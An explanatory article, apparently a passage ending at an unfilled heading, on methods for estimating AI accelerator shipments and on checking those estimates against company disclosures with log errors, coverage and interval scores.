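# Checking estimates of AI chip shipments against what companies later disclosed

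## How AI chip shipments are estimated and what companies reveal

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A handful of companies design nearly all of them and seldom say how many they have sold, so research groups, market analysts and banks estimate the number. Occasionally a company does publish a count, and comparing it with earlier estimates is the most direct way to test how good those estimates were.

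### The chips and the units

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips. In *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI credits it with about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 percent of their combined computing power. Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020. The Hopper generation began in late 2022 with the H100, the standard AI chip of the next two years, and later added the H200, much the same chip with more memory. Blackwell chips, first the B200 and then the B300, began shipping in late 2024 and made up most of Nvidia's sales by mid-2025. Each Blackwell package holds two pieces of silicon, so it is easy to count one package as two chips by mistake. Nvidia also designed weaker chips for China, including the H800 and the H20, to comply with American export rules. Its next generation, Rubin, had started to ship by autumn 2026, though Epoch AI notes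 that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the quarter ending in July.

Some of Nvidia's biggest customers also design their own chips. Google has the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), which it develops with the chip company Broadcom. Amazon has Trainium and the older Inferentia, and Meta has MTIA. In China, the main designers are Huawei and the much smaller Cambricon.

A chip counts as shipped once it has reached its buyer. The installed stock is the number of chips already running in data centers, and it lags behind shipments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install. It does not subtract retired chips, because sales have grown so fast that the older chips hardly affect the total.

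Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, because a raw count would treat an A100 and a B300 as equal. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion per second, and multiplies by the number of chips. An A100 then counts for about 0.32, an H20 for 0.15 and a Trainium2 for 0.67. Among Google's chips, an old TPU v4i counts for about 0.07 and a TPU v7 for 2.3, so a million TPUs can equal 70,000 H100-equivalents or 2.3 million, depending on the version. The ratios come from specification sheets, and a chip's relative speed on real workloads can be higher or lower.

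Epoch AI estimates that the world's cumulative stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them sold during that year. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million. The newest figure, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), is a 2.6-fold rise in total computing capacity over a year. At that rate, the stock would reach a little over 30 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. Google's TPUs alone added another 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With growth this fast, a three-month delay between delivery and entry into service would make the running stock about a fifth smaller than the delivered stock.

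### Three ways of estimating

A revenue-based estimate divides what a seller earned from a chip by what the chip sells for:

*chips shipped = revenue from the chip ÷ average price*

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips to outside customers, told investors that its MI300 chips brought in over $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. Press and analyst reports put the price of the main model, the MI300X, between $10,000 and $15,000. At the midpoint of $12,500, $1 billion in revenue would mean 80,000 chips. A sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 lists 80,701 for that quarter, with a range of about 63,000 to 103,000. The same $1 billion would mean about 67,000 chips at $15,000 each and 100,000 at $10,000, so uncertainty about the price alone could account for most of Epoch's range.

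Epoch AI gets its ranges from a Monte Carlo simulation. A program repeatedly draws random values for revenue, the mix of chip models and prices from ranges the researchers consider plausible, then divides revenue by price to get the number of chips. The middle result becomes the estimate. Cutting off the lowest and highest 5 percent of results leaves the 90 percent interval, which should contain the true value nine times in ten.

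Revenue is the most certain part of an estimate of Nvidia's shipments, because Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and separates computing from networking. Computing came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The split between chip generations is less certain, and Epoch AI infers it mostly from Nvidia's comments on its earnings. Prices are the least certain part, with reports for an H100 in 2024 ranging from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some were for the bare chip and others may have been for a share of a complete server. Epoch AI settled on $25,000 to $32,000. For Blackwell chips, which mostly ship in racks of 72, it used $33,000 to $42,000 for the first version and called this "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. A price estimate that is 10 percent too high makes the chip count 9 percent too low in every quarter that uses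 that price.

Google's TPU has no ordinary market price, because Google has been the only direct buyer. Epoch AI takes Broadcom's reported AI revenue, keeps the 65 to 70 percent that Broadcom attributes to custom accelerators, and estimates Google's share of that. It then estimates the chip's price by adding up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging and applying Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60 percent margin. Epoch AI considers margins from 50 to 65 percent plausible, which would put the price of the same chip between $2,000 and about $2,860. The choice of margin alone can therefore change the estimated chip count by more than 40 percent.

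A customer-based estimate starts from the buyers:

*chips bought = spending on AI servers ÷ price per server × chips per server*

In 2023, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gave a price of $270,000 for an eight-chip H100 server. At that price, a company that spends $10 billion on these servers gets about 296,000 chips. An analyst who can learn the number of servers from manufacturers or their suppliers doesn't need to divide spending by price. The market research firm Omdia does this by combining server shipments, supply-chain contacts and buyers' capital spending. The approach suits a market with few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The approach also shows who has the chips, which analysts can't learn from a seller's total revenue.

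Outsiders cannot retrace most of these counts, though. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an early version of Epoch AI's methodology, cites an Omdia figure of 1.3 million Amazon-designed chips deployed in 2024, with no breakdown by model. Amazon's older chips have only around 30 percent of the computing power of a Trainium2, so converting the 1.3 million into total computing power requires guessing the mix of models.

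Bank analysts sometimes start further up the supply chain. Morgan Stanley forecast Trainium production from the packaging capacity set aside for it at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips. This method counts chips at the factory, some time before buyers receive them. SemiAnalysis takes a broader approach that includes production volumes, server prices and a model of individual data centers. TechInsights, a firm best known for taking chips apart to see how they work, has published yearly totals for Nvidia's shipments.

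A site-based estimate uses the buildings. A data center full of AI chips gives off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, works out how much heat they can remove, and infers the electrical power of the computers inside. The number of chips follows:

*chips = power of the computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × overhead)*

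For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies the power the AI chips draw by 1.74 to account for the processors, memory, networking and other equipment around them. A Trainium2 draws about 500 watts, so with this overhead, 100 megawatts would support roughly 115,000 of them.

In the two cases where Epoch AI could get the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of other reference values, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same values, so this range overstates the model's accuracy. More cautiously, Epoch AI says 80 percent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misreading a photograph can cause larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building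 of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

Surveys of data center sites also miss any that nobody has found. Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) had earlier collected 500 systems from company announcements and other public reports for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and estimated their coverage at 10 to 20 percent. Both groups had to use chip sales estimates to work out how much they were missing.

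The methods also borrow from one another in other ways. Epoch AI's revenue model for Nvidia takes some of its prices from SemiAnalysis and the bank HSBC. For its site model, Epoch AI often has to guess which chips are in a building, and it bases those guesses on its own *AI Chip Owners*, which draws on the sales estimates and on outside analysts. Two published counts may therefore agree because they share an input, and an error in that input would skew both in the same direction.

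### Who gives a range

An estimator is well calibrated if the truth falls inside their 90 percent intervals about nine times in ten. Testing this requires estimates that give a range with a stated probability. A single figure can be checked for accuracy, but it doesn't show how much error the estimator expected.

Epoch AI is the main group that publishes such ranges. The top of most ranges is about twice the bottom, though the width varies a good deal. In its January 2026 table, the range for sales in the last quarter of 2024 is 580,000 to 797,000 for Nvidia's H100 and H200, and 118,000 to 242,000 for Google's TPU v6e. Some of the ranges don't come from a model. In a note to the table, Epoch describes its unit ranges for Huawei's chips as "relatively unprincipled" and warns readers against taking them too literally. The Amazon rows had no ranges.

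Public estimates from Omdia, TechInsights, SemiAnalysis and the banks are mostly single figures. Epoch AI says the analysts it used for Cambricon do not publish their underlying models, so it treats their numbers as point estimates. When a bank gives a range, as Morgan Stanley did with 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, it may not say how likely the true number is to fall within it. An actual count of 1.5 million would count against the estimate if that range were a 90 percent interval, but would be unremarkable if it were a 50 percent one.

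### What companies publish

Stock-market filings are the most dependable disclosures, because listed companies answer to regulators for what they put in them. Most filings report sums of money rather than numbers of chips, but Cambricon's 2025 annual report lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold across all its products.

Earnings statements and investor calls are looser and often more useful. Amazon said in its February 2026 results that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Broadcom's executives have said on investor calls what share of its AI revenue comes from custom chips. Companies give rounder numbers in keynote speeches, such as the totals for Hopper and Blackwell that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed on a slide in late 2025. More informally, Elon Musk has posted details of the Colossus data centers, built by his company xAI, on his social network X.

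Some companies disclose computing capacity as electrical power. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, and converting those figures into chips involves the same overheads and guesses as a site-based estimate. Other disclosures are too vague to be much use for testing estimates, such as Meta's statement in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Google gives no TPU count. Companies choose when and how to disclose, so the estimates that can be checked are not a random sample.

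### Why anyone checks

Governments treat AI chips as strategic goods. The United States restricts their export to China, and Pilz and colleagues describe computing power as a potential tool for governing AI more widely. If countries agreed to limit computing power, each would presumably have to declare how many chips it holds, and the others would want an outside figure to compare with the declaration. The estimates described here are the obvious candidates. The less accurate they are, the larger a discrepancy must be before it suggests a false declaration.

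Epoch AI's *AI chips* page uses customs records to estimate how the world total is divided among countries. It places 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggled chips are harder to place, and Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total near 2 million.

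Suppose an inspector has an outside estimate that such a country holds 2 million chips, accurate to within a factor of 1.5 either way, which is typical of Epoch AI's published intervals. The inspector could not object to any declaration between 1.33 million and 3 million. A government that held 2 million chips, 660,000 of them smuggled, could leave out all the smuggled chips, declare 1.34 million, and pass. If the estimate were accurate to within 10 percent, the lowest acceptable declaration would be about 1.8 million, and the inspector would notice the omission.

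## Matching an estimate to a disclosure

Two counts of Nvidia's chips can differ by a factor of three, or even five, and both be correct, because they may cover different products, different months, or different stages between an order and a running machine. Before measuring an estimator's error, a researcher has to find the estimate as its author originally published it, judge how firm the company's figure is, make the two numbers count the same thing, and check that the estimator didn't already know the company's figure.

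### Finding the original estimate

Estimates change after publication, sometimes because a company has disclosed something. Amazon published its count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips on February 5, 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now gives the same number because Epoch AI adopted Amazon's count. In early January, before the disclosure, Epoch AI's figure was about 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the change to March 23, when the group stopped inferring the number from Amazon's largest data centers.

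An older copy of the data, a table from January 28, is still embedded in an Epoch AI article on chip production. It lists 125,000 Trainium2s for each quarter of 2024, 425,000 for each of the first two quarters of 2025 and 575,000 for each of the last two, a total of 2.5 million. The Trainium2 rows give no range, but each has a note that the researchers were "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. Notes like this are worth copying along with the numbers, because here the note is the only indication of how uncertain the researchers were.

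The January 28 table isn't the first version either. Epoch AI released the database on January 8, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and revised its model of Google's TPUs three weeks later. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent but their combined computing power by 36 percent, because Epoch AI now assumed that Google had switched to its newer chips sooner. The choice of version therefore matters much more when checking computing power than when checking units. The same update also changed the rows from fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, so two rows with the same label may cover different months. The earlier numbers may be available in web archives or the history of the group's code repository.

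The public can often see a commercial analyst's estimate only through press coverage, and reporters don't always agree on what the estimate was. Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold half a million chips in the third quarter of 2023. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* (2023) reported this as H100s alone, while Club386's *Nvidia sold 500,000 AI GPUs, Meta and Microsoft purchased most* included the older A100s. Epoch AI's January table gives 260,000 H100s for roughly the same months, or 315,000 chips with A100s added. Omdia's estimate was therefore 92 percent higher than Epoch AI's if it covered only H100s, and 59 percent higher if it included A100s. Until someone finds Omdia's own wording, there is no point in checking the estimate against anything.

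An estimate is much easier to match to a disclosure if the estimator also published the inputs. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold about 3 million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2024. The inputs included $96.4 billion of data center revenue from 2023 on, a chip share of 81 to 86 percent, and a price of $20,000 to $40,000 per H100. Epoch also said that, for simplicity, it had treated every chip sold from 2023 on as an H100. So the 3 million is not a count of physical H100s, and a later disclosure of H100 sales would not be a fair test of it.

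### How firm the disclosure is

Unit counts in company filings are the firmest disclosures, but they still need a close reading. The 117,436 chips Cambricon sold in 2025 include small embedded chips that bring in about $65 each. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,200 of these, which leaves a very tight estimate of about 110,200 data center chips.

An estimate is consistent with a keynote number if it falls within the range of values that could have been rounded to that number. If Nvidia rounds to the nearest hundred thousand, "1.3 million" could mean anything from 1.25 to 1.35 million, about 4 percent either way. Huang's figure of "4 million" for sales of Hopper chips leaves 12.5 percent either way if he rounded to the nearest million. But Epoch AI suspects that the head of a listed company would round down, in which case "4 million" could mean almost 5 million.

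Some disclosures are only lower bounds. On its earnings call, Amazon put its Trainium2 count at "over 1.4 million", which rules out an estimate of 1.2 million but not one of 1.6 million. Epoch AI argues that 1.4 is specific enough to rule out 1.5 million or more. That seems reasonable, since a company with 1.5 million chips would probably want to say so, but it is still an assumption, and anyone who relies on it should state it with the result.

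A plan is even weaker evidence, because the chips don't exist yet. In late 2024 Intel told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025. By mid-2025 it had written off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that Intel reached the target. An estimate of 80,000 would have looked far too low next to Intel's guidance, but it might well have been right. Meta's often-quoted figure of 350,000 H100s also began as a plan.

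An order commits the customer more firmly than a plan does, but it is not yet a sale. Delivery may take many months, and the customer may still change its mind.

### Nvidia's 3.6 million Blackwells

At its developer conference in March 2025, Nvidia showed a slide about the "Top 4 US CSPs" (cloud service providers). It listed 1.3 million Hopper GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its AI chips) for 2024 and 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs "so far" for 2025. A line below the Blackwell figure read "2-GPUs per Chip". Nvidia had counted each of the two dies, or pieces of silicon, in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the 3.6 million GPUs were 1.8 million packages.

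A Hopper chip has only one die, so the slide's two figures are in different units. Counted in packages, the four companies' total rose 38 percent, from 1.3 million to 1.8 million, whereas the slide's unadjusted figures imply a rise of 177 percent.

Nvidia counted GPUs in two ways within the same set of slides. One slide gives 72 Blackwell GPUs per rack, and another gives 85,000 "GPU dies" in 600 racks, or about 142 per rack. Both describe the same kind of rack, with 72 packages and 144 dies. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) called the die count a new rule of "Jensen Math", after Nvidia's chief executive, and noted that Nvidia was going to call its first Rubin rack NVL144 even though it would also hold 72 packages. Dividing the die count by two won't always give the number of packages, because the later Rubin Ultra has four dies per package.

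Converting dies to packages doesn't show whether anyone had received the chips. Jander (2025), in *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories*, wrote that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had "already bought" the 1.8 million packages. Cherney, Bajwa and Kachwala (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta*, that Huang told financial analysts the four companies had *ordered* as many as 3.6 million GPUs. Huang added that the number understated demand because it left out Meta, smaller cloud providers and startups.

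Nvidia's revenue shows that Reuters had the better description. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. In the next quarter, Nvidia's computing revenue was about $35 billion, going by the shares that Epoch AI gives, and Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of it, or about $24 billion. Blackwell revenue from all customers therefore came to roughly $35 billion by late April. At $33,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range, 1.8 million packages would have cost $59 billion, so most of them must still have been on order in March.

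The slide cannot show whether Epoch AI's January 2026 table is accurate. The table estimates that about 722,000 Blackwell packages had been sold worldwide by the end of March 2025. The slide's figure of 3.6 million is five times as large, or two and a half times as large after converting dies to packages. But the table counts sales to all customers, while the slide counts orders from four customers, with no delivery date. The slide could be used to test an estimate of those four companies' orders as of March 2025.

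### Made, sold and switched on

A count of chips at the factory runs about two months ahead of a count based on revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the completion of the silicon about 10 weeks before the sale of the complete chip (range 8 to 14 weeks) and the start of packaging about 8 weeks before the sale. Accounting rules allow the seller to book revenue only when it delivers. Installation adds a further delay, and when Epoch AI estimates which Nvidia chips OpenAI uses, it allows several months between Nvidia's sale and the chips going into service.

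These delays matter most when sales of a new chip are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that about 201,000 Blackwell packages had been sold by the end of 2024 and 722,000 by the end of March 2025. If every buyer took three months to install them, only 201,000 would have been running at the end of March. A site-based estimate of 201,000 and a revenue-based estimate of 722,000 could then both be correct.

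Some chips are manufactured but not sold. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 stock, which Epoch AI estimates was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Estimates based on TSMC's packaging capacity would include all of these chips, unlike estimates based on Nvidia's revenue.

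The number of chips a company has also differs from the number it bought in a given year. According to Epoch AI's table, Nvidia sold 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. By the end of that year, it had sold 3.6 million since their launch, or 35 percent more. Reporters often leave out the words that show which number an executive meant.

### China and the calendar

Huang's totals for Hopper and Blackwell leave out sales to China. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's China-only chips in separate rows, so they are easy to exclude from its estimate too. Its table has 963,000 H20s for 2024. Mistakenly adding them to the H100s and H200s would raise the number of Hopper chips by 36 percent but their total computing power by only 5 percent.

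Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is numbered one year ahead of the calendar year it mostly covers. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024) puts Nvidia's revenue "in 2023" at $60.9 billion, the total for the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. Broadcom's fiscal quarters run about two months ahead of the calendar. To convert to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes sales were steady within each fiscal period, which puts some chips in the wrong quarter when sales are growing quickly.

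Moving the end date by a few weeks can noticeably change an estimate. Huang's totals ran through October 2025. In Epoch AI's table, 277,000 of the 2.54 million Blackwell packages sold through October 26 were sold that month. Stopping at the end of September, when the quarter ends, would leave out 11 percent of the estimate.

### 3.76 million GPUs or 1.3 million

TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data center GPUs in 2023, almost three times the 1.29 million in Epoch AI's January 2026 table. Epoch AI's total consists of 889,000 H100s, 193,000 A100s and 209,000 of their Chinese-market versions. Both figures are estimates, so neither can verify the other, but it is still useful to check whether they actually disagree.

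TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly has 98% of the AI GPU market* gives TechInsights' revenue figure for the 3.76 million chips as $36.2 billion, an average of about $9,600 each. Epoch AI uses $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100. The average is below the low end of Epoch's range for an A100, which suggests that TechInsights' count must have included many cheaper data center cards, such as Nvidia's T4, L4 and A10.

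The figures for 2022 support the same conclusion. Data Center Dynamics reports that shipments grew 42 percent in 2023, which implies about 2.65 million units in 2022. TweakTown puts Nvidia's 2022 revenue from these units at $10.9 billion, or about $4,100 per unit. Nvidia's main AI chip that year, the A100, cost more than twice as much.

A little algebra shows how many of the 3.76 million could have been flagship chips:

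*flagship chips = (total revenue − total units × price of a cheap card) ÷ (price of a flagship chip − price of a cheap card)*

The price ranges and mix of chips from Epoch AI imply that the average flagship chip cost about $26,500 in 2023. If the average cheap card cost $2,000, the formula gives 1.17 million flagship chips and about 2.6 million cheap ones. At $1,000 per cheap card it gives 1.27 million flagship chips, and at $3,000 it gives 1.06 million. All three flagship counts are fairly close to 1.29 million.

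This agreement shows that both counts could be about right, but it doesn't confirm either, because both start from much the same Nvidia revenue and the calculation takes its flagship prices from one of the two sides. It also suggests a small fault in the lower count. Epoch AI rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU, down to zero, so its model converts any money spent on L40s into extra flagship chips. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At H100 prices, that could inflate the count by up to about 100,000 chips.

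Arithmetic on units and revenue is a better guide to what a category contains than its name. TweakTown calls the 3.76 million "AI GPUs", although many were presumably cheap cards doing other work. *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024), also from TechInsights but covering a different category, puts the whole market for 2023 at only $17.7 billion, with 65 percent going to Nvidia. That is $11.5 billion, less than a third of the $36.2 billion in the GPU count. Arithmetic can also show reporters' mistakes. TweakTown says AMD and Intel shipped 710,000 chips between them, but the two totals in the same article, 3.85 million and 3.76 million, leave room for only 90,000.

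### Whether the estimator knew the answer

An estimate can only be tested against a disclosure that its author hadn't seen. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s can be tested against Amazon's count, which Amazon announced a month later. The 1.4 million in the current version is Amazon's own number, so comparing it with that count wouldn't test Epoch's estimate.

The database as a whole came out after Huang had disclosed Nvidia's totals, and Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices with those totals in mind. Matching the totals is still some evidence for the model, because failing to reproduce them at plausible prices would have counted against it. But the match can't show how far off the estimates would have been without the disclosure.

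An estimate can use a company's revenue and still be tested against its disclosed chip count, because revenue alone doesn't reveal the number of chips. The test is not valid if the price comes from the same source as the revenue. Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Dividing the $100 billion by that price gives exactly 4 million, but this doesn't test the estimate, because the price was calculated from the disclosed count.

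An estimate can also depend partly on a company's earlier disclosures. Amazon said that its data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500,000 Trainium2s by October 2025 and would have a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI used these statements and satellite images to estimate that the site had 714,000 in late December, and gave New Carlisle a narrower range because of Amazon's statements. If Amazon later published a year-end count for the site, the comparison would mostly test how well Epoch AI had estimated the number of chips added in the last two months.

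When estimates share sources, checking them against a disclosure also provides fewer independent tests. Epoch AI drew on TechInsights and SemiAnalysis for its 2024 count of Google's TPUs. If Google published a count for that period, comparing all three groups' estimates with it would be closer to one test than three.

Forecasts should be kept separate from estimates made after the period they cover. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted how many Trainium2 chips TSMC would make that year. Even if the bank had understood Amazon's plans perfectly, its forecast could have been wrong because Amazon was free to change them. A change of plans can't explain an error in an estimate made after the year has ended.

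### Accepting or rejecting a pair

An estimate and a disclosure are worth comparing if all of the following hold.

1. Someone has a dated copy of the original estimate, with its range if it had one. A press report will do only if it makes clear which chips and which months the estimator meant.
2. The company gave a number of chips that existed on a known date. Plans fail, and orders can test only an estimate of orders. A figure with "over" in front of it can show that an estimate was too low, but not that it was too high.
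3. Both numbers refer to the same unit, stage, products, countries and dates, or published figures make it possible to convert one into the other.
4. Whoever does the conversion writes down every guess, as a range, before working out the error. Amazon's word "landed", for example, could mean delivered or running, and it is tempting to choose the reading that gives the better score. If the guesses add more uncertainty than the estimator's own range, the pair isn't worth keeping.
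5. The estimate came out before the disclosure, and the estimator had no early access to the company's count.

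## Measuring the error, the intervals and the common direction

### Log error

Suppose an analyst estimates that a company bought 200,000 chips, and the company later says it bought 100,000. The estimate was 100 percent too high. If the analyst had said 50,000, it would have been 50 percent too low. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of two, but the percentages make one look twice as bad as the other. Log error treats them alike:

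*log error = ln(estimate ÷ disclosed value)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The estimate of 200,000 has a log error of +0.69, the estimate of 50,000 has −0.69, and a perfect estimate would have 0. Small log errors are close to percentage errors. An estimate that is 10 percent too high has a log error of +0.095, and one that is 10 percent too low has −0.105. A larger log error can be turned back into a ratio by raising e (about 2.718) to that power, so +0.2 means the estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

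Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, explains that choosing between prediction methods by their average percentage error also systematically selects those whose predictions are too low. An estimate can't be more than 100 percent too low, but it can be too high by any amount. Suppose a company is equally likely to have 100,000 or 400,000 chips. An analyst who guesses 200,000 will be off by either 100 or 50 percent, an average of 75 percent. An analyst who guesses 100,000 will be off by either 0 or 75 percent, an average of 37.5 percent. With squared log errors, the guess of 200,000 does better, averaging 0.48 against 0.96 for a guess of 100,000 or 400,000.

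Log errors also suit chip estimates because analysts multiply and divide their inputs, so the log errors of those inputs add or subtract. If an analyst divides a revenue figure that is 5 percent too high (+0.049) by a price that is 10 percent too high (+0.095), the chip count has a log error of 0.049 − 0.095 = −0.046, which means it is about 4.5 percent too low.

The drawback is that log error ignores the size of the shipment. A 10 percent error counts the same whether it amounts to 11,000 Cambricon chips or 400,000 Nvidia chips. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in forecasts of COVID-19 cases in large and small countries, and recommends using log errors alongside errors in plain units. An inspector who cares about a country's total computing power would want both.

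### Bias and scatter

Two hypothetical analysts, Ana and Ben, each estimate the chip purchases of six companies. Ana's log errors are +0.15, +0.18, +0.20, +0.20, +0.22 and +0.25. Ben's are +0.30, +0.20, +0.10, −0.12, −0.20 and −0.28. Both are off by 0.20 on average, but all six of Ana's estimates are too high, compared with three of Ben's.

*Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends measuring bias and accuracy separately. For bias, it uses the median log error, which is +0.20 for Ana and −0.01 for Ben. For accuracy, it uses the median absolute log error converted to a percentage, which is 22 percent for both.

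The difference matters most when someone adds up the estimates. If each of the six companies really had 100,000 chips, Ana's total would be 733,000 instead of 600,000, which is 22 percent too high. Ben's total would be 614,000, which is 2 percent too high, because most of his errors cancel. His estimate for any one company is still no more reliable than Ana's.

### Coverage and width

Suppose Ana and Ben had each given 90 percent intervals that ran from their estimate divided by 1.25 to their estimate times 1.25. Such an interval contains the true value if the log error is at most 0.22 in either direction. Five of Ana's six intervals would contain it, and four of Ben's six, so their coverage would be 83 percent and 67 percent. Ana's coverage is higher even though all her estimates were too high. Coverage only measures how often the intervals contain the true value, so it can be high despite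 a consistent bias if the intervals are wide enough.

An analyst could also easily achieve the right coverage with useless intervals. Nine intervals from zero to a billion chips and one from one chip to two would give coverage of exactly 90 percent. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) argues that forecasters should make their predictions as sharp, or narrow, as they can while keeping them calibrated.

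They also show how badly a calibration check can mislead. In one of their simulations, a head forecaster assigns each of 10,000 forecasts at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, one always forecasts too low, and the third centers the forecasts correctly but makes them too wide. These flaws nearly cancel out, so on the standard calibration check the combined forecasts look almost the same as a perfect forecaster's.

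A check of coverage therefore also needs to measure how wide the intervals are. On the log scale, an interval's width is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound. An interval from 80,000 to 160,000 chips has a width of ln 2, or 0.69, and so does one from 2 million to 4 million. Most of Epoch AI's intervals are about this wide.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in a single number, and lower is better. For an interval from *l* to *u* and a true value *y*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, write it as:

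*score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)*

If *y* is inside the interval, the distance is zero and the score equals the interval's width. Here α is the probability the analyst assigns to values outside the interval. For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.1 and the multiplier 2/α is 20.

For chip counts, the score is calculated from the natural logarithms of the interval's two ends and the disclosed count. Suppose an analyst's 90 percent interval is 80,000 to 160,000 chips. If the company discloses 100,000, the interval contains it and the score is 0.69. If the company discloses 200,000, the disclosure exceeds the top of the interval by ln(200,000 ÷ 160,000), or 0.223. The penalty is 20 × 0.223 = 4.46, and the score is 5.16.

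A more cautious analyst might have said 50,000 to 250,000, which contains both values and scores 1.61 each time. If the analyst with narrower intervals has nine hits and one miss like those above, the average score is 1.14, which is better than the cautious analyst's 1.61. With two misses in ten, the average is 1.59, still slightly better, but with three it rises to 2.03, which is worse.

Because the penalty for missing the true value is multiplied by 20, analysts can expect their best score when they report the 90 percent interval they actually believe. Suppose an analyst raises the top of an interval slightly. The width always grows by that amount, but the penalty shrinks by 20 times that amount only if the true value lies above the interval. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the analyst thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the true value is higher.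 The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best interval leaves a 5 percent chance on each side.

Statisticians call a score *proper* if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the theory and traces the interval score to work from 1968 and 1972. It puts a minus sign in front of the formula so that higher scores are better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower scores as better. A score stays proper if researchers first take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. Bosse and colleagues point out that this is true of any transformation that keeps the numbers in the same order. But taking logarithms can change which forecaster scores best, so a researcher should choose the scale before looking at the results.

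Reporting coverage and average width separately isn't quite enough. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95 percent intervals on 100,000 simulated forecasts each. All three had coverage within a tenth of a percentage point of 95 percent. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79 and a score of 10.64, where lower is better. Another method had an average width of 4.00 but a better score of 9.55. The narrowest method scored worse because its intervals shrank to almost nothing just when the outcome was hardest to predict. An analyst of chip sales would make the same mistake by giving a narrow interval for a chip that had just launched and a wide one for a chip that had sold for years.

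The forecaster whose coverage is closest to the target doesn't always have the better score. Bracher and colleagues compared two models that forecast flu in the United States one week ahead. One model's 80 percent intervals contained the outcome 88 percent of the time, and the other's contained it every time. The second model had the better score, even though its coverage made it look too cautious, because its intervals were about as narrow as the first model's.

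Bracher and colleagues also recommend splitting the average score into interval width, penalties for forecasting too high and penalties for forecasting too low. This split shows the direction of the errors, which coverage does not. All of Ana's penalty would come from estimating too high, while Ben's would come from estimating both too high and too low.

### Rounded and one-sided disclosures

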